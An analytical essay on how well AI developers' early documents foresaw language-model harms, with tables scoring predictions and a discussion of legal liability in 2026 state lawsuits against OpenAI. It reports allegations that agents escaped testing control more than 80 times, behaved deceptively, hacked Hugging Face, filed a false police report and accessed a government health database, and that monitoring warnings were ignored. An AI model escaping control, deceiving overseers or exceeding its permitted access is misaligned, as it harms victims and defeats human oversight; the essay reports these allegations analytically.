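According to Xinhua, California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it had disclosed only 27 of these incidents to the public. In November 2026 four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other cases, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database.

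The table compares the eight predictions with what followed. The earliest document for each prediction is the first in which a developer's staff clearly named the harm. In most rows, that document is specifically about language models.

| Harm | Earliest developer document | Prominence there | Measured outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | GPT-2 announcement, February 2019 | Among the main reasons for withholding the model | OpenAI stopped over 40 networks by October 2025, including fraud and hacking | Occurred, with less effect than feared |
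| Student cheating | GPT-2 report, November 2019 | A few words in brackets | 18% of British undergraduates surveyed had used AI text directly in their work | Foreseen but hardly examined |
| Bias | GPT-2 report, 2019 | A series of tests | Models favoured white-associated names in 85% of CV tests | Foreseen and studied, but not solved |
| False statements | GPT-2 model card, November 2019 | One sentence | 20% of assistants' answers about news had major errors | Foreseen; DeepMind explained it well in 2021 |
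| Emotional dependence and self-harm | Solaiman and Dennison, 2021 (self-harm); LaMDA paper, January 2022 (dependence) | Brief mentions | About 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning, and about 0.15% heightened attachment | Foreseen but given too little weight |
| Jobs | Account of the 2020 workshop on GPT-3, 2021 | General remarks | Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell 13% relative to others | Right direction, too vague to test |
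| Insecure code | Codex paper, July 2021 | Tests of about 30,000 answers | 45% of results had a known weakness, in tasks that invited one | Foreseen accurately |
| Systems acting on their own | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, 2016 | The whole paper, but about AI in general | California alleges over 80 losses of control at OpenAI | General problem foreseen, but not its form |

### Precision and recall

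The table makes developers look better than they were, because every harm in it is one that some developer had named. A fairer test needs two measures:

precision = listed harms that occurred ÷ all listed harms

recall = actual harms that were on the list ÷ all actual harms

A list with high precision contains few false alarms, and a list with high recall misses little.

The six misuses listed in the GPT-3 paper are a convenient sample for measuring precision. Misinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent essays and pretexting have all happened. The sixth, abuse of legal and governmental processes, is doubtful. The Florida Attorney General describes a growing number of court filings that cite cases ChatGPT invented, and a California lawyer whom a court fined $10,000, but such lawyers have usually been careless rather than trying to abuse the court. The list's precision is 83% (5 of 6), or 100%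 if the sixth misuse is counted as having happened.

A test of recall needs a list of harms from people who were not trying to grade the developers. The complaints of the eight states provide one, if their allegations stand in for actual harms. Bernard and Hendrix describe nine main kinds. None of the nine is among the GPT-3 paper's six misuses, so that list has a recall of zero on this sample. DeepMind's longer list of 21 risks does much better:

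| Harm alleged by the states | On DeepMind's 2021 list? |
|---|---|
| Helping with violence | Yes, as leading users to illegal acts |
| Encouraging suicide | Yes |
| Dangerous medical advice | Yes |
| Poor tax advice | Yes, as harm from false information |
| Building dependence | Partly, in a comparison with video recommendations |
| Collecting children's data | Partly, as misuse of what users confide, without mention of children |
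| Encouraging delusions | No |
| Weakening critical thinking | No |
| Agents breaking into computers | No |

Recall is 44% (4 of 9) if only clear matches count, and 67% (6 of 9) if partial matches count too. Whether to count a partial match depends on how generous the reader is, and readers tend to be more generous once they know what happened. In 2026, a sentence about video recommendations looks like a warning about companion chatbots, but few people would have read it that way in 2021. Developers could address this by recording, with each prediction, what event would fulfill it.

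The states' list is a biased sample too. Lawyers look for harms that have identifiable victims and may involve illegal conduct, so the list hardly mentions propaganda or cheating. The GPT-3 paper's predictions would have matched a list by teachers or election officials more closely.

A developer can easily raise recall by adding entries to its list. Suppose OpenAI had added 30 guesses to its six misuses, and five of the guesses had come true, each matching a different harm on the states' list. Recall would have risen from zero to 5 ÷ 9, or 56%, and precision would have dropped from 83% to 10 ÷ 36, or 28%. A company faces almost no penalty for false alarms, but they make it harder for staff to decide which of the 36 warnings to act on.

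Vague predictions can score well on both precision and recall. A list with the single entry "the model may harm people" would score perfectly on both, but nobody could use it to decide anything. Neither measure accounts for prominence. A sentence about cheating counts as much as several pages about propaganda, although managers would learn far more from the pages about what the researchers thought was important.

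### What prior knowledge means for liability

In a negligence case, a court asks whether a reasonable company would have foreseen the general kind of harm that occurred and taken more care. The company need not have predicted the exact event. Knowledge matters in other ways to some of Florida's ten claims. Under the state's consumer law, a company acts wilfully if it knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, and each wilful violation can cost it up to $10,000. In the gross negligence claim, the Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI consciously disregarded the danger.

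Documents from before ChatGPT could therefore be valuable to a state, but Florida makes poor use of them. The Florida Attorney General quotes OpenAI's founding promise to put humanity before financial return, a 2017 diary in which Greg Brockman asked what would make him a billion dollars, and Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". These quotations may persuade a jury that OpenAI's leaders were greedy or reckless, but a general fear of extinction is weak evidence that they expected a chatbot to encourage a teenager's suicide.

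Florida says that OpenAI has known since "at least 2023", when it published its technical report on GPT-4, that its models could give dangerous advice. The sentence Florida quotes from that report begins "As with prior GPT models", which implies that OpenAI had known for longer. Florida does not cite OpenAI's studies of GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI's hazard analysis of July 2022 would have been stronger evidence, since it named encouraging suicide as a direct harm.

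OpenAI could use the same documents in its defence. They show that it looked for risks, published what it found and trained its models to behave better. The hazard analysis was about a model for writing code, and a company that lists a possible harm has not admitted that the harm is likely. OpenAI could also argue that the benefits justified the remaining risk. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Iowa's attorney general answered that she and her colleagues refused to accept that.

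If courts treat published warnings as proof of guilt, lawyers will advise companies to stop publishing them. Google's lawyers were already softening research papers in 2020. But withholding warnings protects a company less than it seems to, because a company can also be liable for what it should have known, and its competitors' papers are evidence of what the industry knew. A sensible court would probably give a company credit for finding a risk and hold it responsible for how it responded.

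California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 depends more directly on foresight. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The claim about warnings fits the 2018 malicious use report, which three of OpenAI's staff co-wrote. But that report was about people who use AI to attack others, and it did not describe a developer's own agents escaping from a test.

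On 16 July, before OpenAI disclosed its role, Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting", KQED reported. This supports California's position on the danger of automated hacking in general, but it is weaker evidence on whether OpenAI should have expected its own models to carry out such an attack.

California's better argument is about what OpenAI knew in 2026. The California Attorney General alleges that the company removed safeguards from its models for testing, knew they could behave deceptively, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. A New York Times investigation, carried by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), gives some support for this outside the lawsuit. It reports that two employees had emailed senior executives months earlier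 to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to keep the release on schedule. A specific warning to people who could act on it is much stronger evidence of foreseeability than anything OpenAI published before ChatGPT.

OpenAI said it was working on the problem and that California was suing it over something "every major AI lab" faced, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The claim that other labs face the same problem could help OpenAI, since it suggests that nobody yet knows how to prevent such incidents, but it could also hurt the company, because a developer that knows a danger is common has more reason to prepare for it.

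The fines California seeks are small for a company of OpenAI's size. Xinhua reports that the state wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, though the court could count violations differently. California also wants a court order forcing OpenAI to stop the practices the state calls unlawful, which would matter more than the fines. In September, Perry (2026) reported in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* that Florida had also asked for a temporary injunction to restrict ChatGPT's development while its case continues. To get lasting orders, both states will have to prove their allegations.
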